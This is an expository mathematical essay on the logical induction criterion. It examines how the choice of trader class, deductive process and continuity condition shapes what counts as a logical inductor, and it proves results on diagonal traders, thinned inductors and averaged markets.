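# How the logical induction criterion depends on its choice of traders and deductive process

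## The logical induction criterion and the choices built into it

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its central condition, the logical induction criterion, treats probabilities as prices. A reasoner who gives a statement probability 0.6 must buy or sell, at 60 cents, a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no efficient trading strategy can win unlimited money from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This is still the usual formulation, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives it in much the same terms.

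A full statement of the logical induction criterion must specify which trading strategies count, which stream of proofs determines what a share is worth, and how abruptly a strategy may react to prices.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty

Someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs may still not know what it will output. The output may depend on an input she has not seen, such as the result of a coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical. Only observation removes it, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on what she observes. Alternatively, the program may compute something she has not worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This uncertainty is logical, and she can remove it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

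Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is provable, so every statement implies it, including "1+1=2". An ideal Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of "1+1=2". Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

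The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability rests on the same assumption. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds, that together lose her money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) argued that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability are irrational because they expose their holder to a Dutch book. But a bookie who has computed the digit of π can buy φ at any price below a dollar and be certain to win. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Eells, like Ian Hacking before him, asked for a weaker standard.

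*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents its criterion as a weakening of this sort. The criterion limits the bookie's computing power and values bets by what has been proved so far, not by the full truth. It also allows losses, even certain ones, as long as they stay bounded. The classical argument required no comparable choices, because its bookie had no limits and its logic was already complete.

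### Markets, proofs and traders

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. On day $n$ it gives every sentence φ of a chosen formal language a rational price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more time. The definition does not require the prices in a column to be consistent, so a market may price both φ and its negation at 0.9.

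A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \ldots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences counted as proven by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Another example is a curated database to which a community of mathematicians submits machine-checked proofs. *Logical Induction* calls this "a rather barren notion" of deduction. The definition does not require the sentences to arrive in a sensible order or at a steady pace, or even to be true.

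A process is *complete* for a theory if in the end it rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with that theory. Many processes are complete for PA, since a complete process stays complete if it delays every theorem by a million days or swaps the order of two theorems.

A share also needs a value before any proof arrives. A *plausible world* on day $n$ is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that agrees with everything in $D_n$ and respects the logical connectives (for example, it makes "φ and ψ" true exactly when it makes both φ and ψ true). The set of these worlds is $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$. Equations such as "1+1=2" and sentences that begin with a quantifier count as atoms, so some plausible worlds make "1+1=2" false until the deductive process settles the matter. This leniency keeps the definition computable, because a finite calculation can check whether truth values for finitely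 many sentences fit $D_n$, while no general procedure can check whether they fit all the consequences of arithmetic.

A *trader* is a rule that gives, for each day $n$, a *trading strategy*. The strategy is not an order for a fixed number of shares. It consists of formulas, one for each sentence it deals in, which take the prices up to and including day $n$ and return a number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. With formulas $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_k$ for the sentences $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_k$, the strategy is

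$$T_n = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \xi_j \cdot \bigl(\varphi_j - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_j)\bigr),$$

where each bracket stands for one share bought at the day's price. If the formulas come out at three shares of φ, priced at 40 cents, and minus two shares of ψ, priced at 30 cents, the order costs 60 cents. A more typical strategy compares φ with its double negation, then buys the cheaper of the two and sells the dearer in proportion to the gap. It makes money from the inconsistency and needs no view on whether φ is true.

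The formulas may use only the prices of sentences, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and the reciprocal $1/\max(1,x)$, which never exceeds 1. Every such formula is continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the trade only slightly. A trader must also be efficiently computable, meaning that some program writes down its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. This limit covers only writing the formulas, which are evaluated at actual prices afterwards.

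After $n$ days, a trader's net worth in a world $\mathbb{W}$ is its cash balance, plus one dollar for each share it holds of a sentence true in $\mathbb{W}$, minus one dollar for each such share it has sold short. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth is bounded below but not above over all days $n$ and all worlds plausible on day $n$.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader who buys one share a day. Let $t$ be the first day on which the sentence appears in the deductive process, and assume that nothing in the earlier sets settles it. By day $n$, before $t$, the trader has paid $n/2$ dollars for $n$ shares. The shares are worth $n$ dollars in plausible worlds where the sentence is true and nothing in the rest, so the trader's net worth is $n/2$ in some worlds and $-n/2$ in others. Its lowest value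 is $-(t-1)/2$. From day $t$ on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the net worth is $n/2$ in all of them. If the sentence appears on day 101, the trader has risked 50 dollars, and by day 1,000 it is 500 dollars ahead in every plausible world.

Now suppose that the deductive process never proves "1+1=2". The prices are just as unreasonable as before, but the same purchases no longer exploit the market, because the net worth takes the value $-n/2$ on every day $n$ and so has no lower bound. (This variant follows from the definition and has no published source.)

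A trader can exploit the market even if none of the sentences it buys is ever proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the disjunction is in $D_n$, every plausible world makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in each world. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market.

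### The criterion with its parameters visible

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of traders and $D$ a deductive process. A market $\mathbb{P}$ satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to $\mathcal{C}$ and $D$ if there is no trader $T$ in $\mathcal{C}$ for which the set

$$\Bigl\{\, \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Bigr\}$$

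is bounded below but not above. Such a market is a *logical inductor*, always relative to some trader class and some deductive process. In the original definition $\mathcal{C}$ is the class of efficiently computable traders and only $D$ appears as a variable. Continuity hides one level down, in the definition of a trading strategy, and so restricts what $\mathcal{C}$ may contain.

It follows from the definition that enlarging the trader class $\mathcal{C}$ can only make the criterion harder to satisfy, since a market that withstands a class withstands every part of it, whereas changing the deductive process $D$ can make it harder or easier. More proofs leave fewer plausible worlds, which can create exploitation, as the proof of "1+1=2" does, or remove it. Suppose a market prices some sentence φ at $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, and a trader buys one share a day. All the shares together cost less than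 a dollar. If $D$ never settles φ, then on every day $n$ some plausible world makes φ true and the holding is worth $n$ dollars there, so the trader exploits the market. If $D$ refutes φ on day $t$, the trader's net worth never exceeds $t-1$ dollars, and from then on it lies between minus one dollar and zero in every plausible world, so the trader does not exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time because polynomial-time functions have convenient closure properties, but they write that their framework is "not wedded to this definition". A stricter limit, such as a running time of order $n^2$, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a looser limit would give smarter ones that run slower. In the 2017 version they repeat that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". They think that the method would work just as well with linear-time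 traders, but that the resulting market would lack some of the desirable properties of the original.

The 2016 paper also treats the language of trading formulas as flexible, describing it in a footnote as "somewhat arbitrary". According to the paper, the formulas need to be continuous, rich enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing, and such that a program can write them down compactly in polynomial time. The paper places almost no requirements on the deductive process. Its atoms need not be mathematical. They could be the bits of a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict the video feed.

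Garrabrant and colleagues are firmer about continuity. They hold that something like it is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, but they mention substitutes, such as strategies that specify a range of acceptable trades instead of a single one. They seem to care more about what continuity does than about the exact condition.

*Logical Induction* argues for its criterion by showing how much follows from it. The criterion was designed for computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper derives ten further properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. For example, prices converge, become consistent in the limit, and approach 1 on any efficiently generated list of theorems, often long before the proofs arrive. The paper concludes that the criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about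 logical facts. This claim about rationality fits a little awkwardly with the paper's relaxed view of the choices built into the criterion, because the theorems that support the claim are about particular choices.

### Where each choice enters the existence proof

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion with polynomial-time traders. They build the market from three routines. Budgeter keeps each trader within a fixed budget, TradingFirm uses it to merge all the polynomial-time traders into one, and MarketMaker sets prices against the merged trader.

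The construction depends on the trader class through TradingFirm, which requires a computable list of every trader in $\mathcal{C}$. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list sets a time limit for each program. It has one entry for each pair of a program $M$ and a polynomial $f$. On day $n$, that entry runs $M$ for $f(n)$ steps and uses the strategy $M$ outputs, or makes no trade if $M$ has not output a valid one. The list therefore contains only polynomial-time traders and includes each of them at least once.

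On day $n$ the firm employs the first $n$ traders on the list. It cannot simply add up their trades, since the unlimited losses of a foolish trader could swallow the gains of a shrewd one. So it enters each trader many times over, with budgets of $b = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ dollars, and gives the copy of trader number $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. (The infinite sum is harmless: beyond some computable size a budget never binds, and the remaining terms collapse into one.) All the copies together can lose at most

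$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b} \cdot b = 2$$

dollars. If some trader exploits the market, then so does one of its budgeted copies, and the firm's net worth is at least that copy's net worth times its weight, minus 2. The weight may be minute, but an unbounded sum times a positive constant is still unbounded. Hence if any trader in the class exploits the market, the firm exploits it too.

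The deductive process enters in Budgeter. Whether a trader has overspent depends on the worlds in which one values its holdings, and Budgeter uses the plausible ones. If on an earlier day the trader's net worth was $-b$ or lower in some world plausible on that day, Budgeter cancels the trade. Otherwise it multiplies the day's strategy by

$$\inf_{\mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \; \frac{1}{\max\Bigl(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{\,b + \mathbb{W}\bigl(\sum_{i<n} T_i\bigr)}\Bigr)}.$$

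The numerator of the inner fraction is the amount the trade would lose in world $\mathbb{W}$, and the denominator is the money the trader has left in that world. If a trader with a budget of 2 dollars has already lost 1 dollar in the worst world, and the trade would lose 4 more there, the factor is one quarter and the scaled trade can lose at most the remaining dollar.

The buyer of "1+1=2" shows why the firm needs copies of a trader with every budget (the figures here are derived from the definitions, not taken from a source). Suppose the price stays at 50 cents and the proof arrives on day 101. After 20 days, a copy with 10 dollars is down 10 dollars in some plausible worlds, and Budgeter permanently stops it from trading. A copy with 51 dollars never reaches its limit and collects its winnings after the proof arrives. Under a slower deductive process, that copy would fail too, and one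 with a larger budget and a smaller weight would collect instead.

Continuity enters in MarketMaker. This routine takes the firm's strategy and the past prices, and looks for a price list at which the strategy gains almost nothing in any world. Start from a provisional list $\mathbb{V}$. Raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the strategy would buy at $\mathbb{V}$, or lower it by the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

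$$\mathrm{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\varphi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\varphi) + T_n(\mathbb{V})[\varphi])\bigr),$$

where $T_n(\mathbb{V})[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of φ that the strategy buys at those prices. The strategy deals in finitely many sentences, so the candidate price lists form a finite-dimensional cube. Since the trading formulas are continuous, the adjustment is a continuous map from this cube into itself, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a list that the adjustment leaves unchanged.

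At that price list, the strategy buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells a sentence only if its price is already 0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world. If the strategy buys $0.8 - p$ shares of φ at price $p$, the listed price is 0.8 and it does not trade. If it buys a share at any price, the listed price is 1. The exact fixed point may be irrational, so MarketMaker searches the rational price lists by brute force until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These gains total at most one dollar over all days.

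Each day, TradingFirm composes a strategy from the price history, and MarketMaker sets that day's prices to counter it. TradingFirm's profit never exceeds one dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader in the class does.

MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. Its bound holds in every world, plausible or not, so Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the given trader cannot exploit its prices relative to any deductive process. In this construction, the market learns from the stream of theorems indirectly, since the theorems affect prices only by determining which traders still have money. The algorithm accepts any deductive process as an input, which is more than the criterion requires.

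The construction also involves choices that the criterion does not specify, such as the order of the traders on the list and the order in which MarketMaker tries rational prices, so there are many logical inductors even when $\mathcal{C}$ and $D$ are fixed. The 2016 paper leaves both orders open, although the running time depends heavily on them. No logical inductor is a practical tool, because over a theory as strong as PA, none has a computable bound on how long its prices for theorems take to come close to 1.

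### Sentences about their own price

Arguments about these choices, and about continuity above all, keep returning to one family of sentences. A *self-referential price sentence* is true exactly when its own price on a given day is below a stated value. For a threshold $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and a day $n$, it is a sentence $\chi_n^p$ for which the theory proves

$$\chi_n^p \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n^p) < p.$$

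By Gödel's diagonal lemma, any theory that can represent computable functions has self-referential sentences. Peano arithmetic (PA) is such a theory. Because a market is a computable function, statements about its prices can be written as statements of arithmetic.

Suppose a sentence says that its own market price is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true and each share pays a dollar. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is false and shares pay nothing. Every price is therefore wrong, and anyone who can see the exact price knows whether it is too low or too high. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example in which a friend with a high-precision brain scanner asks how likely you find the claim that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 percent. As you become more confident that the claim is true, you have more reason to expect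 it to be false.

The continuity requirement excludes any trader that could buy such a sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, because that trader would leave no price at which the market clears. Against continuous traders, a logical inductor's price for $\chi_n^p$ on day $n$ converges to $p$ as $n$ grows. The price gets so close to $p$ that no efficient trader can tell which side of $p$ it will be on. After day $n$, though, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price and determine whether the sentence was true. The market avoids exploitation here partly because the rules exclude traders that would act on the exact price.

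Anyone who takes the criterion as an account of rationality has to say whether the trader class, the deductive process and the continuity condition are part of what it is to reason well with limited means, or settings that could just as reasonably have been chosen differently. A market that polynomial-time traders cannot exploit can still be exploited by a larger class of traders, and a market that satisfies the criterion for one deductive process can fail it for another that is complete for the same theory.

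## Which classes of traders the criterion can use

Suppose the trader class contains only traders that never buy or sell anything. Their net worth is zero on every day in every world, so they exploit no market. Every market then satisfies the criterion, including one that prices "1+1=2" at 10 cents and its negation at 95 cents forever. If we add the trader that buys one share of "1+1=2" every day, the criterion excludes that market, provided that the deductive process eventually proves the sentence. The criterion still doesn't constrain the price of Goldbach's conjecture.

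Enlarging the class of traders can only make the criterion stricter, so a market that withstands all exponential-time traders is also a logical inductor in the original sense. But no computable market can satisfy the criterion if the class contains every trader that a program could carry out. Using that class would have removed the time limit, which looks arbitrary, and left one privileged criterion.

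### What the existence proof needs

The existence proof merges the traders in the class into a single firm, which requires a program that takes two numbers $k$ and $n$, always halts, and returns trader $k$'s strategy for day $n$. The list of traders this program generates may include some from outside the class, because if no trader on the list can exploit the market, no trader in the class can either. The proof therefore covers any class contained in some computable list, even if no program can decide which traders belong to the class.

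We can easily produce such lists by cutting programs off at a time limit. Replacing the original polynomial limits with $c \cdot 2^{n^c}$ for $c = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ gives a list of the exponential-time traders. Any other computable list of computable time limits also works, including limits that grow as towers of exponentials.

Without a time limit, the device fails because the firm could wait forever for a program that never outputs a strategy for the day, and no general method identifies such programs in advance. No better device can replace it, because there is no computable list of the computable traders. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a chapter on universal methods of prediction, gives the standard argument for functions on the natural numbers. Suppose a computable list $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ consisted of all the computable functions that return a value for every input. Then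 $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be such a function, but it differs from each $f_n$ at the input $n$, so it is not on the list.

The same argument applies to traders. Given a computable list of traders, we can define a new one that on day $n$ copies trader $n$'s strategy and adds one share of "1+1=2" to the order. The new trader is computable and differs from every trader on the list.

This only shows that one way of building a market fails. Another construction might work without a list, so the impossibility needs a direct proof.

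### A trader that runs the market's own program

Let the deductive process be complete for a consistent theory that can represent computable functions, such as PA, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be any computable market. Let $\chi_n$ be the self-referential sentence that is true exactly when $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 1/2$.

Since $\mathbb{P}$ is computable, a trader can contain the market's program. On a day $n$ when it has no bet outstanding, it runs that program to get the exact price $p$ of $\chi_n$. If $p$ is below one half, $\chi_n$ is true, and the trader buys one share. If $p$ is one half or more, $\chi_n$ is false, and the trader sells one share. It waits until every plausible world gives $\chi_n$ the right truth value, then bets on the next day's sentence.

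A finite calculation determines whether $p$ is below one half, so the theory proves or refutes $\chi_n$, and a complete deductive process excludes the wrong answer after finitely many days.

A purchase earns $1 - p$, which is more than 50 cents, and a sale earns $p$, which is at least 50 cents. While a bet is open, some plausible worlds may count it as lost, but the loss there is at most 50 cents in either case. The trader's net worth therefore never falls below minus 50 cents. After 200 settled bets it has made at least 100 dollars, and its gains have no upper limit. It exploits $\mathbb{P}$, and since $\mathbb{P}$ was an arbitrary computable market, no computable market withstands all computable traders. (This proof follows from the definitions and is not taken from a source.)

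The continuity requirement does not exclude a trader that computes the listed price in advance. This trader uses the computed price to decide whether to buy or sell one share on day $n$, so its order is a constant function of the listed prices and therefore continuous. Only the limit on running time protects an inductor from this trader.

The trader spends nearly all of its running time computing $p$. It can keep the rest short by spending at most $n$ steps on day $n$ checking whether its last bet has been settled, although it then finds out late. So if the market could price $\chi_n$ in polynomial time, the trader would run in polynomial time too, and the market would not be a logical inductor. The trader can also limit itself to $q(n)$ steps, for some fixed polynomial $q$, and not bet on days when it hasn't finished computing $p$ by then. It still wins unlimited money if the market's program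 finishes within $q(n)$ steps on infinitely many days. For every polynomial $q$, then, a logical inductor needs more than $q(n)$ steps to price $\chi_n$ on all but finitely many days.

It follows that there is no strictest computable standard. Take any class with a computable list, and a computable market that withstands it. The trader that runs this market's program exploits the market, so it was not in the class. Put it at the head of the list. The enlarged class still has a computable list, so some other computable market withstands it, while the old market does not. The step can be repeated with the new market, and so on without end. (One could take the class of all traders that happen not to exploit some favourite market. That class may have no computable list, so the argument does not cover it, but it describes the favourite market more than it sets a standard for judging it.)

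There are price sequences that withstand every computable trader, but they are not computable. Suppose an oracle could answer whether a given program ever halts on a given input. The firm could then ask, before running a program, whether it will output anything for that day, and skip it if not. The rest of the existence proof goes through unchanged. The resulting prices are safe because no computable trader can run the procedure that sets them. (This, too, is worked out from the definitions.)

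### Putnam's universal learning machine

Hilary Putnam made a very similar argument in the philosophy of induction in 1963. Rudolf Carnap had hoped to define a *degree of confirmation*, a function that would determine how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a "universal learning machine" and gave a diagonal proof that no such machine is possible.

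Putnam considers an endless row of objects, each of which has or lacks some property. He asks two things of a learning method. If the row follows a computable pattern, the method's probability that the next object fits the pattern should eventually rise above one half and stay there. The method should also be effectively computable, which later expositions tighten to plain computability. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof that no method can meet both demands. Given any computable method, we build a row one object at a time. If the method's probability that the next object has the property, given all the objects before it, is more than one half, the object lacks the property. Otherwise it has the property. The resulting pattern is computable because the method is, yet the method's probability that the next object fits the pattern never rises above one half.

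In both Putnam's proof and the proof about markets, an adversary runs the reasoner's program and makes the truth contradict its prediction. Putnam's adversary does this by choosing the facts. The facts of arithmetic are fixed, so the proof about markets uses Gödel's diagonal lemma to construct a sentence whose truth depends on the market's price for it.

Because of this difference, a reply that was open to Carnap does not work here. He said that no physicist would take seriously a law such as "the objects in prime-numbered positions are red", and wanted a method to learn only laws of finite span, in which each object depends on a fixed number of its immediate predecessors. One can restrict the patterns that nature is supposed to follow, but a market for arithmetic has to price every sentence of the language, including the sentences $\chi_n$.

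Putnam thought that the hypothetico-deductive method did better than Carnap's. At each point, it uses the earliest proposed hypothesis that has fitted all the data so far. It comes to accept any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that neither approach has a real advantage over the other, whether they are compared as specific methods or as underlying architectures. No specific method of either kind meets both of Putnam's conditions.

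Logical induction fits this distinction between an architecture and a specific method. The existence construction is an architecture when its list of traders is left blank, and any computable trader can go on that list. Filling in the list turns the construction into a specific method, which some computable trader exploits.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin responded to the same difficulty by giving up computability. The chapter *Solomonoff Induction* describes the simplest version, a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. A predictor's score is its cumulative *log loss*, the sum of $-\log p$ over the outcomes that occur, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to each. If predictor $i$ has weight $w(i)$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $-\log w(i)$ on every possible sequence. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor with weight 1/1,024 can beat the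 mixture by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. Sterkenburg calls the mixture "universally optimal", then withdraws that description because the mixture is not computable and so is not one of the possible predictors.

TradingFirm's weights serve much the same purpose as $w(i)$, but logical induction stays computable by limiting the competitors. Its market, like the mixture, is outside the class of competitors it succeeds against. A reasoner who satisfies the polynomial-time criterion does as well as competitors that have far less computing power than she does, which is a weaker achievement than doing as well as anyone could with her resources.

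### What is uncomputable under every class

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two other demands that Putnam made of an inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough for science, and so include at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They prove that these demands conflict if the probabilities must respect proof. No computable function both gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and gives "φ or ψ" the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

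Their proof uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem instead of Putnam's sequence. Given such a function, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each one or its negation to a collection, always keeping the collection's probability above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and a computation that approximates the probabilities finds it. The finished collection would be a computable, consistent and complete extension of PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

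Mercier and colleagues also show that a *limit computable* function can meet both of their conditions on probabilities over PA. Limit computability is weaker than computability. It requires only that some program produce, for each input, a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. They see little value in this for finite beings, because at no finite stage can one tell from the program's guesses how close they are to the right value.

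The limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA form a function of this kind, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, where $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$ is the value to which the price of φ converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limits always exist, obey the laws of probability, and equal 1 for every theorem of PA. By the 2026 theorem, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is therefore not computable. It is limit computable because the daily prices are guesses that converge to it. A larger trader class cannot change either fact.

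*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* does not cite the work on logical induction, although it ends by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically. A logical inductor seems a fair candidate, as long as one accepts daily prices that may be inconsistent. The complaint about limit computability still partly applies, since an inductor has no computable rate of convergence. But the criterion also constrains the guesses along the way, because no trader in the class may be able to exploit them. The constraint therefore depends on the choice of class, and another theorem shows how much.

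### Reading a polynomial-time inductor on fewer days

Let $\mathbb{P}$ be a logical inductor against polynomial-time traders over a deductive process $D$. Keep its prices only for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on, and relabel these as days 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In symbols, the new market and the new deductive process are

$$\mathbb{Q}_n = \mathbb{P}_{2^{2^n}}, \qquad E_n = D_{2^{2^n}}.$$

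The theorem is that $\mathbb{Q}$ is a logical inductor over $E$ against *exponential-time* traders. A trader is exponential-time if, for some constant $c$, it writes down its strategy for every day $n$ within $c \cdot 2^{n^c}$ steps.

For the proof, suppose that some exponential-time trader $S$ exploits $\mathbb{Q}$ over $E$. Define a trader $T$ for the original market that trades only on days $N$ of the form $2^{2^n}$. On such a day, $T$ runs $S$ to get $S$'s strategy for day $n$, and replaces each reference to a price on day $i$ with the price on day $2^{2^i}$. So $T$ places the same orders as $S$ at the same prices, but on day $2^{2^n}$ of the original market instead of day $n$.

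The point of the relabelling is that $T$ has much more time than $S$. It may use any number of steps polynomial in $N$, and $N$ is enormous compared with $n$. Since $2^n$ eventually overtakes $n^c$, the number $2^{n^c}$ is eventually smaller than $2^{2^n}$, which is $N$ itself. The figures for $c = 2$, leaving out the constant factor, are these:

| $n$ | Original day $N = 2^{2^n}$ | Steps allowed to $S$, $2^{n^2}$ |
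|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 33,554,432 |
| 6 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | about $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ |

For $n \ge 4$, a number of steps proportional to $N$ is enough. $T$ can store its strategies for the earlier days in advance. Hence $T$ is a polynomial-time trader.

We now check that $T$ exploits $\mathbb{P}$. On day $2^{2^n}$, $T$ has the same holdings as $S$ has on day $n$, and the same worlds are plausible, so the two have the same net worth. $T$'s net worth therefore has no upper bound, since $S$'s has none. Between those days $T$ does not trade. The deductive process may prove more sentences, but this only removes plausible worlds, so $T$'s lowest net worth cannot fall. $T$'s losses are therefore bounded and its gains are not, which contradicts the assumption that $\mathbb{P}$ is a logical inductor.

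The double exponential covers limits such as $2^{n^2}$. If "exponential time" meant only $2^{cn}$ steps, reading the market on days $N = 2^n$ would be enough, because $2^{cn}$ is then $N^c$, a polynomial in $N$. For faster-growing limits, one reads the market on even sparser days, chosen so that a trader can easily recognise them. No computable schedule can be sparse enough for all computable traders at once, because such a schedule would produce a computable market that none of them could exploit, which is impossible.

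The stronger inductor $\mathbb{Q}$ still requires a lot of computation. To announce its prices for day 5, it must carry out everything that $\mathbb{P}$ does for day 4,294,967,296. It out-computes its exponential-time traders by doing far more work per day.

The converse of the theorem fails. A counterexample is a market that lists the prices of an exponential-time inductor $\mathbb{Q}$ on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and on all other days prices every sentence at 0 if the day number is even and at 1 if it is odd. Its prices on the sparse days are excellent, but the full sequence does not converge. A trader can buy a share for nothing on day 6, sell it for a dollar on day 7, and do the same on days 10 and 11, 14 and 15, and so on, without risk.

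### What a larger class leaves unchanged

The theorem also settles which limiting prices are possible. Because $\mathbb{P}$'s prices converge, any infinite selection of its days gives the same limits:

$$\mathbb{Q}_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_{2^{2^n}}(\varphi) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) \quad \text{for every sentence } \varphi.$$

Fix a theory such as PA and consider all inductors over all deductive processes complete for it. Each polynomial-time inductor has an exponential-time counterpart with the same limits, and the thinned process $E$ is complete for the theory whenever $D$ is, since in the end both contain the same sentences. In the other direction, each exponential-time inductor already is a polynomial-time inductor. The two criteria therefore allow exactly the same limiting prices over the theory. (The step from the theorem to this conclusion is derived here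 without a source.)

Adopting the stricter criterion does not change which final opinions a reasoner can reach about Goldbach's conjecture or about sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. The trader class affects when beliefs arrive. If a trader is interested in a single sentence and a calculation is too long for today, the trader can run it on some later day, when more time is allowed, and can still bet on the sentence then. More computing power per day is decisive only for bets with a deadline, such as a bet on $\chi_n$ that a trader must place on day $n$, before the answer is common knowledge.

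The conclusion does not extend to arbitrarily weak classes of traders, since prices need not converge if the only traders never trade. It also compares inductors that share a theory but may have different deductive processes. The exponential-time inductor $\mathbb{Q}$ receives proofs on the much faster schedule $E$, and the theorem does not guarantee that exponential-time traders would be unable to exploit it if the proofs arrived on the schedule $D$.

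### The average of two inductors

Two markets can both satisfy the polynomial-time criterion over the same deductive process even if one withstands many more traders than the other. The average of two such markets can fail the criterion.

Let $\mathbb{P}$ be any logical inductor over PA, and let $\chi_n$ again be the sentence that says $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 1/2$. Let $f(n)$ be the larger of $n$ and the number of steps $\mathbb{P}$ takes to price $\chi_n$ on day $n$. The existence construction gives a second market $\mathbb{P}'$ over the same deductive process for a larger class of traders, those that run in time polynomial in $f(n)$. This class has a computable list because $f$ is computable. The class includes the polynomial-time traders, so $\mathbb{P}'$ is also a logical inductor in the original sense.

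The sentence $\chi_n$ is about its own price in $\mathbb{P}$, and that price on day $n$ tends to one half as $n$ grows. In $\mathbb{P}'$, however, $\chi_n$ is an ordinary sentence about the output of another program. A trader with time polynomial in $f(n)$ can run that program, find out whether $\chi_n$ is true, and bet accordingly whenever the price in $\mathbb{P}'$ is noticeably wrong, keeping its unsettled bets below one share in total. This trader would exploit $\mathbb{P}'$ if the errors did not tend to zero, so the price $\mathbb{P}'_n(\chi_n)$ approaches 1 when $\chi_n$ is true and 0 when it is false.

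Now let a third market list the average of the two prices for every sentence:

$$\mathbb{A}_n(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) + \mathbb{P}'_n(\varphi)\bigr).$$

For large $n$, the market's price for $\chi_n$ is close to 3/4 if the sentence is true and close to 1/4 if it is false. A polynomial-time trader cannot compute whether $\chi_n$ is true, but it can infer this from the price. It buys when the price is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25 cents, then waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence and repeats, earning about 25 cents each round.

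A continuous strategy can do this. At price $a$, the trader buys $4a - 2$ shares, so it buys one share at 75 cents, sells one at 25 cents, and trades none at 50 cents. It may lose money on early bets, before the prices settle into their pattern, but there are only finitely many of those and it never has more than one bet open. The trader therefore has bounded losses and unbounded gains, so $\mathbb{A}$ is not a logical inductor.

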